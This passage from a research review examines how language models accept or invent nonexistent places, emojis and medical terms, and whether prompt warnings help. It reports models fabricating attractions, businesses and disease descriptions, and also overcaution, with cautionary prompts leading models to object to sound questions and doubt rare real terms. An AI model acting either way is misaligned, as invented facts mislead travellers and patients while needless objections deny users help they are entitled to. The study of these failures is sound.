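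The most recent and broadest evidence suggests that some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions involving words such as "probably" and "must". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be there? The researchers measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". Scores could range from −100 points for a model that always said no to +100 for one that always said yes.

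| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% | +84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | +10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% | −20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | −25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 80% | −34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 84% | −57 |

Fifteen of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Even two sizes of Qwen3 leaned strongly in opposite directions. Only nine models scored above 50% on both kinds of question, and seven of those leaned towards "no". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the biases may be smaller in normal use.

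Wording could also reverse a model's preference. Claude Opus 4.7 said yes to 10% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 66% of otherwise identical ones that used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and the researchers suggest this ambiguity confuses the models. "Isn't there a seahorse emoji?" might therefore get more false yeses than "Is there a seahorse emoji?" However, none of these studies tested questions about whether something exists.

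### What a yes-bias could explain

For a plain existence question, Hasan and colleagues' measure of yes-bias equals the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. A model with a strong yes-bias would accept many absent emojis but rarely deny a real one. If its answers about the seahorse came from this bias, it should also accept much less plausible absent emojis, such as a photocopier. A fair test would use the same words to ask about real emojis, plausible absent ones and implausible absent ones. The screenshots of the seahorse failure don't include this comparison.

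A yes-bias could add to some models' false positives on existence questions. But it can't explain why the model then picks a fish or horse emoji, or why the model keeps correcting itself. It also does little to explain invented directions and recommendations, because "How do I get to the hot spring?" isn't a yes-or-no question. If a preference for the word "yes" were the main cause, existence questions should produce more errors than questions that presuppose the thing exists, but Jung and Gonen found the reverse.

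The cause also affects which remedy would work. An instruction that made a yes-biased model more willing to say "no" could bring its two error rates closer together. The same instruction could make a model that already leans towards "no", as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the logic questions, deny more real things. If the model has instead learned one false fact about seahorses, the instruction might correct that answer but also make the model deny real emoji, such as the octopus.

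## Made-up businesses and attractions in benchmarks, trip plans and local search

Unlike emojis, the world's cafés have no official list, so researchers counting invented places need another way to establish that a place does not exist. Some make up names and check that a web search finds nothing. Others ask chatbots for ordinary recommendations and look each one up in a large database. The two approaches give very different figures.

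### Questions about made-up businesses

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 language models about things that do not exist, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. They had language models make up names for six types of business, such as restaurants and bars, in 90 cities, and for events and products. Models often recognise names they made up themselves, so two models proposed names, a third combined them, and the three swapped roles. The researchers then searched for each name with the Brave search engine and kept only those it could not find. This left 1,950 names in three sets, each with 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 products.

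A café may exist even if a search finds nothing, because a small one may not appear on the web. But a model is unlikely to have any information about a café that a search engine can't find, so a detailed description of it would still be invented.

The researchers used ten question wordings that assume the thing exists, such as "Can you describe the...?" Llama 3.1 70B, also one of the models under test, then judged whether each answer treated the thing as real. It agreed with human judges on about 95% of a sample of 440 answers. The false acceptance rate, or false positive rate on made-up names, is the share of answers that treated the thing as real.

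Bang and colleagues also made up 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by swapping words between real names, and checked them against databases of real ones. In a separate test, they asked 5,000 questions about facts from Wikipedia and recorded how often each model declined to answer. All of these questions have answers, so the refusal rate is a kind of false negative rate.

| Model | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Accepted made-up species and medicines | Declined questions about real facts |
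|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 11% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 20% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 60% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 67% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 66% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21% | 61% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 59% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 64% | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76% | 91% | 1% |
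| Mistral 7B | 78% | 95% | 8% |

Five of the six models with the lowest rates in the first column also declined more than half of the questions about real facts. The two 70B versions of Llama give the clearest comparison. Llama 3.3 declined 20% of the questions about real facts, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1, but it accepted 15% of the made-up businesses, events and products, compared with 7%. Qwen2.5 14B is the exception, with low rates in both columns, but most of its answers to the Wikipedia questions were wrong.

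The columns come from different kinds of question, which limits the comparison. The Wikipedia questions asked for precise facts, such as a film's rank in a critics' poll, and a model that declines to guess a rank might still confirm that a well-known restaurant exists. The problem is more direct with the two Gemma models, which accepted none of the made-up medicines only because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not.

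Every model was much better at rejecting made-up businesses, events and products than made-up species and medicines. Bang and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion, but their figures contradict it. One possible reason for the difference is that a scientific name contains more clues a model can use to invent a description. A Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico and named its supposed genus, which it could partly have guessed from the form of the name. The name "Storyhouse" suggests little beyond books. Neither set of names included canyons or hot springs, so results for invented ones could resemble either case.

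There is no separate rate for businesses, so even the first column is only partly about places. The researchers also compared businesses and events set in rarely, moderately and frequently mentioned cities and countries, but they report in one passage that the moderately mentioned places had the lowest false acceptance rate and in another that they had the highest. Their explanation fits the second version. They suggest that a model can recognize that it has little information about an obscure city, and has enough information about a famous one to spot a fake, but is uncertain about cities in between.

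All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about any current chatbot. Jung and Gonen's results from 2026 show that the problem has outlasted these models.

### Choosing between a real place and a fake one

The multiple-choice question about the invented Silver Spoon Cafe and the real Haidian Library comes from GeoHaluBench, the test in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The researchers took real places and roads from the public databases OpenStreetMap and Foursquare's Open Source Places. They had Llama 3.1 405B make up plausible names and removed any that matched a real entry. Each city has 2,100 questions, which also cover how places relate to each other and attributes such as addresses.

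Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the 19 models on questions about which places exist in Beijing, choosing correctly 48% of the time. Random guessing scored 41%, and only eight models did better than that. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 44%, while GPT-4o scored just under 41%. The smaller model is unlikely to know more about Beijing, so the scores probably depend heavily on how readily each model picks "None of the other options".

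That option is never correct in the format described, because one of the other options is always a real place. So these are not negative queries, and they don't test whether a model can recognise that nothing fits. A fabrication error still shows that the model chose an invented place, such as the Silver Spoon Cafe, over a real one, but the frequency of these errors is not a false positive rate.

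Most models made more omission errors, relative to fabrication errors, than the researchers expected. The Llama models, especially the smaller ones, were more prone to fabrication. The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is a bigger cause of errors about places than invention. That conclusion is doubtful for ordinary conversation, because the test never requires a model to come up with a name and always offers "None of the other options" as an answer. A chatbot asked for a good café in Beijing has to come up with the name itself and isn't offered that option.

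The researchers also report that models hallucinate more about less prominent cities. This holds for questions about how places relate to each other, but not for questions about whether places exist. Across the seven models tested in every city, average accuracy on existence questions was 47% for Kabul and 48% for Sucre in Bolivia, compared with 41% for Beijing and 42% for London. New York had the highest average, at 50%. Perhaps the made-up names were easier to spot in some cities than in others.

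GeoHaluBench did not test a prompt instruction such as "don't choose a place unless you are sure it exists". The closest it came was a second version of the test with an extra option, "Cannot Determine". Models that often chose this option fell in the rankings because the scoring counts it as a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on existence questions about Beijing seems to have dropped from 41% to 31%, based on detailed results that appear to come from this version. Models may have chosen the extra option in place of correct answers, fabrications or omissions, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these.

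Further training on statements about places, labelled true or false, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on existence questions from 41% to 57% in the version with the extra option. But it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 64%. A traveller can add a line to a prompt but could not retrain the model this way.

### Invented attractions in trip plans

A request for a five-day itinerary in Shanghai has many good answers, so a model can answer it without inventing anything. In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent attractions anyway. They wrote 1,150 requests for trips between ten large Chinese cities, had seven models plan the trips, and looked up each recommended attraction in a database of 3,411. They call the share they could not find the "fictitious attraction rate".

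The name is slightly misleading, because a real attraction that is missing from the database also counts as fictitious. The rate also differs from a false positive rate, because its denominator is the number of attractions the model recommended, not the number of negative queries.

The researchers prompted each model in up to four ways. In "direct" prompts they asked for the plan straight away, and in "step by step" prompts they asked the model to reason first. With ReAct, the model went through rounds of thoughts, actions and observations, and with Reflexion it also criticised and revised its draft.

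| Model | Direct | Step by step | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.9% | 4.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 5.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 5.3% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

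These rates are low, but a trip includes many attractions. If 3% of recommended attractions are fictitious and the errors are independent, a plan with 15 attractions has a 37% chance of including at least one that doesn't exist. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain plans, so a smaller share of plans would be affected.

Qwen3 8B, a small model, had the lowest rate, but it also planned only 35% of the target number of attractions per day, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A planner that suggests only a few famous sights has fewer chances to make one up, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model knows the city better.

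Asking models to reason did not generally help. The rate rose in five of the six models tested with step-by-step prompts, though only negligibly for GPT-5. ReAct and Reflexion more than doubled it for GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that long reasoning clutters the model's context as requirements pile up. Another possible explanation is that their ReAct prompt told the model to supply its own observations, including estimates of missing data, whereas ReAct normally gets observations from a tool such as a search engine. The model could therefore make up an attraction in one step and treat it as fact in the next.

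All four prompts also told the model that it was a professional planner with a complete database of the city's places of interest, but they included no such database. This claim could make a model less likely to leave gaps in the plan or flag names as uncertain. But the prompts also asked for standard place names where possible, which may have steered models towards well-known sights. The effects of these lines are unknown because no prompt omitted them.

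Requests with more preferences led to more unverifiable attractions. Within each of 50 groups of three requests, the destination, budget and dates stayed the same while the number of preferences increased. With direct prompts, GPT-5's fictitious attraction rate was 1.3% with no preferences, 1.4% with preferences in one or two areas and 4.0% with three or four. With ReAct, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 2.0% to 17.9%, then fell to 10.4%. Each extra condition reduces the number of real places that fit, which could make a model more likely to invent one. But some of the preferences concerned only hotels, food or transport, and 50 requests per level is a small sample.

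Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model use external tools, on about 250 of the requests. None of the attractions it recommended were fictitious. Its tools probably searched the same database the researchers used for checking, and if so, this result was almost guaranteed. It is still useful to developers because it suggests that looking places up can remove a kind of error that more reasoning did not.

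### Plans made from a supplied list

A simpler alternative to a search tool is to list real places in the prompt. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 703 trips to 40 Chinese cities. For a trip of up to five days, the model received 50 attractions, ten hotels, eight restaurants per day and the available trains and flights. The lists always contained everything needed for at least one good plan. The prompt also included the warning "Do not modify or invent any information."

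Even so, some plans contained details that did not match the lists. With this prompt, 96.6% of GPT-4o's plans and 93.3% of DeepSeek-V3's matched the lists completely, compared with only 78.0% for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

The 22% of o1-mini's plans that failed include errors other than invented places. Shen and colleagues found that the model occasionally made up travel details but more often mixed up real information, for example by listing a restaurant as an attraction or getting the transport wrong. They do not report how many plans included a place that doesn't exist.

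The figure also applies to whole plans, which fail if even one detail is wrong, so it can't be compared with the fictitious attraction rate in TravelEval. If a plan contains 25 names and other details, and a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, then 22% of its plans will fail, the same rate as o1-mini's.

Changing the procedure helped much more than asking for extra reasoning. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o mini produced a complete plan using only places on the lists 79% of the time, and the ReAct and Reflexion versions did no better. The share rose to 97% when the researchers split the task into steps. The model first ranked the attractions, then arranged the best ones into a schedule, identifying each by its ID number from the list. The system then added nearby restaurants and a central hotel. The ID numbers make an invented attraction easy to detect, but it is unclear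 how much they contributed because so much else changed.

The warning in the prompt is the closest thing in any of these studies to an instruction against inventing places. The model evidently didn't always follow it, but the researchers never ran the same prompt without it, so it might have prevented many errors or none. The model was also given the right information. A chatbot that relies on memory would have to judge whether a place exists, and a rule against inventing things doesn't give it a way to do that.

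### Local search with and without the web

Most people who ask a chatbot for a restaurant do not supply a list of real ones, but the chatbot may be able to search the web. VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* (2026) compared chatbots with and without web search. VOYGR discloses that it is building a service to check whether businesses recommended by AI exist and are open, so it has a commercial interest in finding errors.

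In February and March 2026, VOYGR sent 345 requests about places in more than 50 cities to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. It tested seven set-ups, with and without search. Google's Gemini extracted each recommended place and scored the answers, using Google Search and Google Maps to check the facts. This could favour Gemini, which was also one of the models tested and could use Google Maps when answering.

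VOYGR's main measure of failure is the "fatal flaw", which covers places that don't exist, have permanently closed or are in the wrong area. Without search, 12% to 22% of recommendations had such a flaw. With search, the figure was 12% for Perplexity and 1.6% for Gemini. VOYGR gives 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which it ranks first overall. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 92% for accuracy, so the 8% and the 1.6% may not measure the same thing.

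The published summary doesn't give a separate rate for invented places, but it includes an example. VOYGR asked Claude, without search, for the five best yoga studios in Portland's Hawthorne District. Claude described five, with class prices and the instructors' specialities, but four did not exist. The request was for a fixed number of places in a small area, like an article meant to list seven hot springs in Tasmania.

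Search helped most with requests to find places, raising scores by 10 to 21 points out of 100. For help with bookings, it lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by about five points each and raised OpenAI's by one. VOYGR found that models with search tended to recite facts about the restaurant when the user wanted to know how to book a table, which the score penalised. The lower scores therefore don't show that search made the models invent more restaurants.

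In one test that does involve a false premise, VOYGR asked seven set-ups for help booking a table at Proper, a Buenos Aires restaurant that has permanently closed. All seven gave booking advice, including those with search. A closed restaurant is probably harder to detect than an invented one, because old reviews and articles still describe it as open. A search for an invented restaurant might find nothing, which would be a warning sign.

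A request can also have no good answer even when every recommended place is real. When VOYGR asked for affordable rooftop bars in Gangnam, an expensive district of Seoul, the models recommended real bars, but half of them were champagne lounges with $30 cocktails. No model scored above 12 out of 30 for matching the request, and none included a warning that such bars hardly exist. These are not hallucinated destinations, because the bars are real, but the models seem to have had the same difficulty answering "none" or "very few", and they recommended unsuitable places instead.

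VOYGR concludes that accuracy is "a data problem, not a prompt engineering problem". Data is a plausible explanation, given how much search helped with finding places. But nothing in the published results supports ruling out prompt engineering, because VOYGR compared models and search settings, not instructions. VOYGR also sells data checks, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### The missing test of an instruction

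None of these five studies compares answers with and without an instruction not to invent places, so they can't show whether such an instruction would have helped the tourists in Peru or the marketing firm in Tasmania.

Researchers could build such a test fairly easily by taking made-up businesses from the HalluLens generator and real businesses in the same cities from OpenStreetMap, then asking the same questions about both, with and without the instruction. With 300 made-up names in each condition, a fall in the false positive rate from 19% to 10% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The results for real businesses would show how many correct recommendations are lost when the instruction is added. The sample should include obscure real businesses, because an overcautious model would probably reject those first.

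## A one-line warning against invented medical terms

Medical researchers have run the before-and-after test that is missing for places. In 2025 a team led by Mahmud Omar, working with the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, gave six language models patient descriptions that each contained one made-up term, then repeated the test with a short warning in the prompt. The average share of answers that treated the made-up term as real fell from 66% to 44%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

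### Three hundred cases with one false detail each

Physicians designed 300 fictional cases, each with a single made-up disease, sign or test among otherwise ordinary details. The made-up terms included a blood test called "serum neurostatin", a "cardiac spiral sign" and "Casper-Lew Syndrome" (HealthDay, 2025). One model described Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition that causes fever, a stiff neck and headaches. Those are classic symptoms of meningitis, so the model may have taken them from the patient's case and attached them to the unfamiliar name.

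A patient case that includes Casper-Lew Syndrome presupposes that the disease exists, just as a request for directions to the hot spring presupposes that the spring exists. But the invented disease is only one detail among many, and a model can often say something useful about the patient without mentioning it.

The results depend on how the researchers defined a hallucination. They counted any answer that endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out. Passing answers that leave the detail out is lenient, because a doctor reading an answer that ignores "serum neurostatin" gets no hint that the test doesn't exist. The warning may have worked partly by making models ignore the false detail more often, and the overall rates don't separate that from open correction. A travel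 plan that left out the Sacred Canyon of Humantay without comment would also pass, although the tourists might still go looking for it.

A model can also replace a made-up term with a similar real one without saying so, which Jung and Gonen call silent substitution. In their example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" answers about the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. Such an answer might pass under the Mount Sinai definition because it never mentions the made-up term.

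Deciding whether an answer "elaborates" on a term takes some judgement. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of similar tests, notes that experts helped design and assess the study, so the grading did not rely only on a language model.

### What the warning changed

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the warning as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. In a summary quoted by HealthDay, the researchers say they also instructed the models to use only "clinically validated information" and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. The models received all three instructions together, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped.

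| | Without warning | With warning | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 22 points | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 points | 57% |
| Average of the other five | about 69% | about 48% | about 20 points | about 30% |

The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming that all six models count equally in the average. It shows that GPT-4o benefited more from the warning than the other five models, which on average still accepted nearly half of the made-up terms after it. Without a warning, Distilled-DeepSeek did worst, at more than 80%. Medical Economics names GPT-4o as the best model, at 53%, but also gives a range for the six models that starts at 50%, so the two figures must measure slightly different things.

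Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the average fall, which was one third, and understates the fall for GPT-4o. The average model accepted the false detail in 198 of 300 cases without the warning and 132 with it. That difference is much too large to be chance, but even with the warning, a doctor could not rely on the models to catch a term that doesn't exist.

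### Why a lower temperature made little difference

The researchers also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Medical Economics reports that this had no real effect.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and as *T* approaches zero the program almost always picks the most likely one.

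Lowering the temperature may not help. Suppose an answer depends on one choice, and at a temperature of 1 the model has a 70% chance of starting to describe Casper-Lew Syndrome and a 30% chance of starting to admit ignorance. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a description rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and at zero it is 100%. If the chance of a description were only 30% to begin with, the same changes would reduce it to about 16% and then to zero.

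A lower temperature therefore makes each answer more predictable, but it removes inventions only when the model is already more likely to express doubt. Across a mixture of cases, the inventions it removes can be offset by those it adds. The Mount Sinai result suggests that most of the inventions were not caused by chance in sampling. For many of the made-up terms, a confident description was probably the model's most likely answer.

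### Real terms that sound invented

Maple syrup urine disease is a real inherited disorder, although its name sounds less plausible than "Helkand Disease", which the researchers made up. To find out whether the warning helped models tell real terms from invented ones or just made them question more terms overall, the researchers would have to put real but rare terms into the same cases and count how often the models flagged those as possibly invented. No such control appears in Mount Sinai's account of the study or in those by Medical Economics and HealthDay. Without one, a warning that made a model flag every unfamiliar term would look like a success.

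Jung and Gonen's results suggest a serious possibility that a warning against made-up terms would also make models doubt rare real ones. They compared made-up concepts with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the documents they searched, and with common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for made-up concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones. Models that doubt made-up terms therefore tend to doubt rare real ones too. The comparison did not include a warning, but if a warning works by making models more cautious about anything unfamiliar, much of the harm would fall on patients with rare diseases.

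*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did measure the drawbacks of a cautionary prompt, although it concerned false beliefs about real things. The researchers collected 994 common myths about cancer treatment and used language models to turn them into patients' questions. In one, someone has heard that their 70-year-old mother will get no treatment because her lymphoma is advanced, and asks what to expect. The false assumption is that nothing can be done, when some advanced lymphomas are curable. The researchers selected questions in which a model had missed the false assumption, and physicians approved 585 of them.

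A later version of *Cancer-Myth* added 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained no false assumption. Without special instructions, no leading model it tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions. The researchers then used GEPA, an automated method for improving prompts, to optimise a cautionary instruction, and accuracy rose to as much as 80%. But with that instruction, models also objected to false assumptions in 41% of the questions that had none, and scores on other medical tests fell by a relative 10%.

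Suppose that 13% of patients' questions contain a false assumption, the share Wang and colleagues found in ChatGPT conversations. If the prompt raised the correction rate from 43% to 80%, the model would correct about 48 more false assumptions per 1,000 questions. It would also wrongly object to about 357 sound questions, though it might have objected to some of them without the prompt.

These figures don't measure the downside of the Mount Sinai warning. A prompt optimised to find false assumptions is probably more aggressive than one cautionary line. The cancer questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen ones that a model had failed.

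### GPT-5 and later studies

The same group soon repeated the test on GPT-5 and reported the results in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, consistent with 23 of 300 cases.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning but much better with one, accepting only a third as many made-up details. It may have been better at following the instruction to acknowledge uncertainty. It may also have started to reject anything unusual in a case, including real terms, and the study's abstract doesn't mention a test with rare real terms that could rule this out. Either way, how often a model accepts made-up details without a warning seems to be a poor guide to how well a warning will work. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so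 the two results give little basis for predicting how the models of late 2026 would respond.

The group's 2026 studies examined problems other than made-up terms. In February, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reported that nine models, tested with more than a million prompts, could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. In September, a Mount Sinai-led team published a test of safety reminders, summarised in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026). The team gave 20 openly available models instructions that conflicted with patient safety and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Brief reminders to verify a request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

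That is a relative fall of 39%, close to the average in the 2025 study, but the task was easier in one respect because the choices included a safe action, so the models never had to work out that something did not exist. The study also shows why one answer per question is weak evidence. When the team ran the same case ten times, the model gave the same category of answer every time in only 80.4% of the groups of ten runs. In the rest, the category sometimes changed from safe to potentially harmful.

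Made-up medical terms also appear in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), which tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. The researchers sorted the errors by possible consequences, reasoning that a made-up treatment protocol could affect a patient in ways that a made-up citation would not. The 66% and 44% figures in the Mount Sinai study are not broken down this way. Errors about places also differ in severity, since directions to an imaginary canyon are more dangerous than a description of it.

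### From diseases to destinations

A travel version of the warning could read: "This request may mention places that do not exist. Use only information you are sure of, and say when you are uncertain." It would be most likely to help when the user supplies the false name. If the tourists in Peru typed in a garbled name for a canyon, their case was much like that of a doctor who enters "Casper-Lew Syndrome". But if they asked for hiking ideas and the chatbot invented the canyon, their prompt contained no false detail to flag. The same may be true of the Tasmanian article. The instruction to use only reliable information could still help in such cases, but the Mount Sinai team did not test open requests.

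That instruction is also harder to apply to places. Medicine has textbooks, journals and official classifications of diseases, so "clinically validated information" has a fairly clear meaning. Cafés and canyons have nothing comparable, and many real ones rarely appear in the text that models learn from. If a model has no information about a disease, that is some evidence that the disease doesn't exist, but having no information about a village café is much weaker evidence. A warning that worked equally well on made-up diseases and made-up cafés could therefore lead models to wrongly deny real cafés more often.

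A model's error rate for one kind of thing doesn't reliably predict its error rate for another. When Jung and Gonen asked what made-up concepts meant, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 26% of the technical terms but only 8% of the named entities, which were mostly events. Qwen3 8B accepted 9% of the terms and 16% of the entities. Specialised training also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, accepted 47% of made-up medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for the general model it came from. A travel company therefore could not assume that training a chatbot on travel writing would make it safer.

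The review of medical tests classes the Mount Sinai study as unlike real-world use because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. Medical Economics suggests that typing errors, misheard symptoms or mistakes copied from old records could have a similar effect. But such accidents would usually distort a real term, whereas "cardiac spiral sign" is wholly invented. Travellers may be more likely to ask sincerely about something wholly invented, for example by asking a chatbot for directions to Weldborough Hot Springs after reading about it online.

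Travellers, unlike many hospitals, can usually let the chatbot search the web. Jung and Gonen point out that privacy rules can prevent searches in settings such as healthcare, where a warning in the prompt may be one of the few safeguards available. They noticed that searching often helped commercial chatbots recognise made-up concepts, probably because nothing came up. But a search for Weldborough Hot Springs would have found the Tasmania Tours article while it was online.

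A direct comparison between diseases and places would be fairly easy to run. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) already includes made-up cities, countries, drugs and diseases, all generated the same way. A program learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names and produces new names with similar patterns. The researchers then remove any that match real ones, checking places against the geographical database GeoNames and medical names against biomedical databases, with web searches for both. Asking chatbots about these names and about rare real ones, with and without the same warning, would show whether the warning works as well for cities as for diseases. The test would still need a separate set of names that combine familiar parts, like the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay".

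## Photographs with a wrong location hint

In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested a warning like the medical one in a photo-location task. They gave vision-language models, which read images as well as text, a street photograph and a user's rough idea of where it was, then asked for the exact location. When the prompt warned that the user might be mistaken, the models repeated the hint less often, but their answers became clearly more accurate only for places they could often recognise without a hint.

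The place in the hint always exists, unlike the Sacred Canyon of Humantay. In the main test, the hint is also true. It reads "I took this photo near X", where X is 0.5 to 6 kilometres away, and the chatbot is wrong if it gives X as the answer. Only a second test, on confirming locations, includes false claims.

To correctly answer a question about an invented canyon, a model only has to say that the canyon doesn't exist. But every photograph was taken somewhere, so a model that ignores a misleading hint still has to work out the true location.

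### The ladder of hints

The researchers chose 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the most iconic landmarks. For each site they took nearby places from Wikidata and arranged them in a "context ladder" by distance from the site (0.5–1.5, 1.5–3 or 3–6 km) and by "referenceability", or how often people would use the place to say where they are. A text-only DeepSeek model rated referenceability from 0 to 5. Referenceability is different from fame. In San Jose, for example, Rosicrucian Park gets more Wikipedia views than the Municipal Rose Garden, but hardly anyone uses it to give directions. The researchers allowed two places for each combination of distance band and referenceability level, so the same photograph could have up to 18 hints.

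In the "forced" condition, the model had to name a city, an area and a building, and could not answer "unknown". It could express doubt only through separate confidence scores. When the researchers allowed "unknown", 43.6% of answers named no building, compared with 1.6% in the forced condition.

Two measures describe the answers:

- The hit rate is the share of answers that name a place less than 1 km from the site and are more specific than the city.
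- The echo rate is the share of answers that give the hint itself as the area or building.

An answer can be both a hit and an echo if the hint is less than 1 km away, and it is neither if it names some other wrong place. The rule about cities was needed because the centre of Paris is 0.76 km from one site. Answers that gave only "Paris" had counted as hits there, which raised that site's hit rate by 20.7 points.

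Zhang and Wang call a site "legible" if the models' hit rate without a hint was above 50% (44 sites) and "illegible" if it was lower (65 sites). The labels describe how well the models did, not whether a person could read the street signs.

### How closely answers followed the hint

The models repeated the hint in 29.6% of answers at illegible sites and 18.6% at legible ones. The hint's distance made little difference, with an echo rate of 27.4% in the nearest band and 24.6% in the farthest. The prompt didn't give the distance, so the models had little information for judging it. Referenceability also made little difference, with echo rates of 24.4% for the most commonly used places and 22.9% for the least used. An obscure name didn't indicate a worse hint, because the design included obscure hints at every distance. Zhang and Wang still treat the small difference as a failing, because a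 model could judge from a name how commonly people use it.

They also divided each answer's error by the distance from the site to the hint. At illegible sites the median ratio was 1.00 in the two nearer bands, so if the hint was 2 km off, the answer was typically 2 km off too. Their conclusion that the models were answering with the hint is too strong, because only about 30% of answers at these sites named it, and the median would still be 1.00 if the other answers were split evenly between smaller and larger errors. At legible sites the ratio fell from 0.69 in the nearest band to 0.24 in the farthest, which shows that the models relied much more on the photograph there.

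Hints often helped. At illegible sites, a hint from the nearest band raised the hit rates of the three weakest models by about 17 to 20 points. But at legible sites, it lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's hit rate by about 8 points.

### What the warning changed

The warning told the model that the user's location might be inaccurate or refer to a different nearby area, and that it should rely mainly on the photograph. Zhang and Wang compared 8,215 pairs of answers in which the model, photograph and hint were the same and only the warning differed.

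| | Illegible sites | Legible sites |
|---|---|---|
| Echo rate | 29.4% → 21.0% | 18.7% → 12.6% |
| Hit rate, all hints | 22.6% → 23.0% | 55.2% → 59.2% |
| Hit rate, hint 0.5–1.5 km away | 36.1% → 35.4% | 67.9% → 69.4% |
| Hit rate, hint 1.5–3 km away | 17.7% → 18.1% | 51.4% → 55.5% |
| Hit rate, hint 3–6 km away | 15.8% → 17.3% | 48.2% → 54.2% |

The models followed the warning at both kinds of site. At legible sites, about six fewer answers per 100 repeated the hint, and hits rose by 3.94 percentage points, a gain that is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0008). At illegible sites, about eight fewer per 100 repeated the hint, but hits rose by only 0.46 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.49).

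The scoring rule explains little of the difference in gains between legible and illegible sites. It could have hidden a benefit at illegible sites, because a model that stops repeating a hint 0.7 km from the true location may lose a hit. But in the two farther bands, where repeating the hint always gives a miss, the gains were still only 0.4 and 1.5 points at illegible sites, compared with 4.1 and 6.0 at legible ones.

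The warning also made answers less specific. The share that identified a particular building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%.

The differences between models support the idea that a model needs something to replace the hint with.

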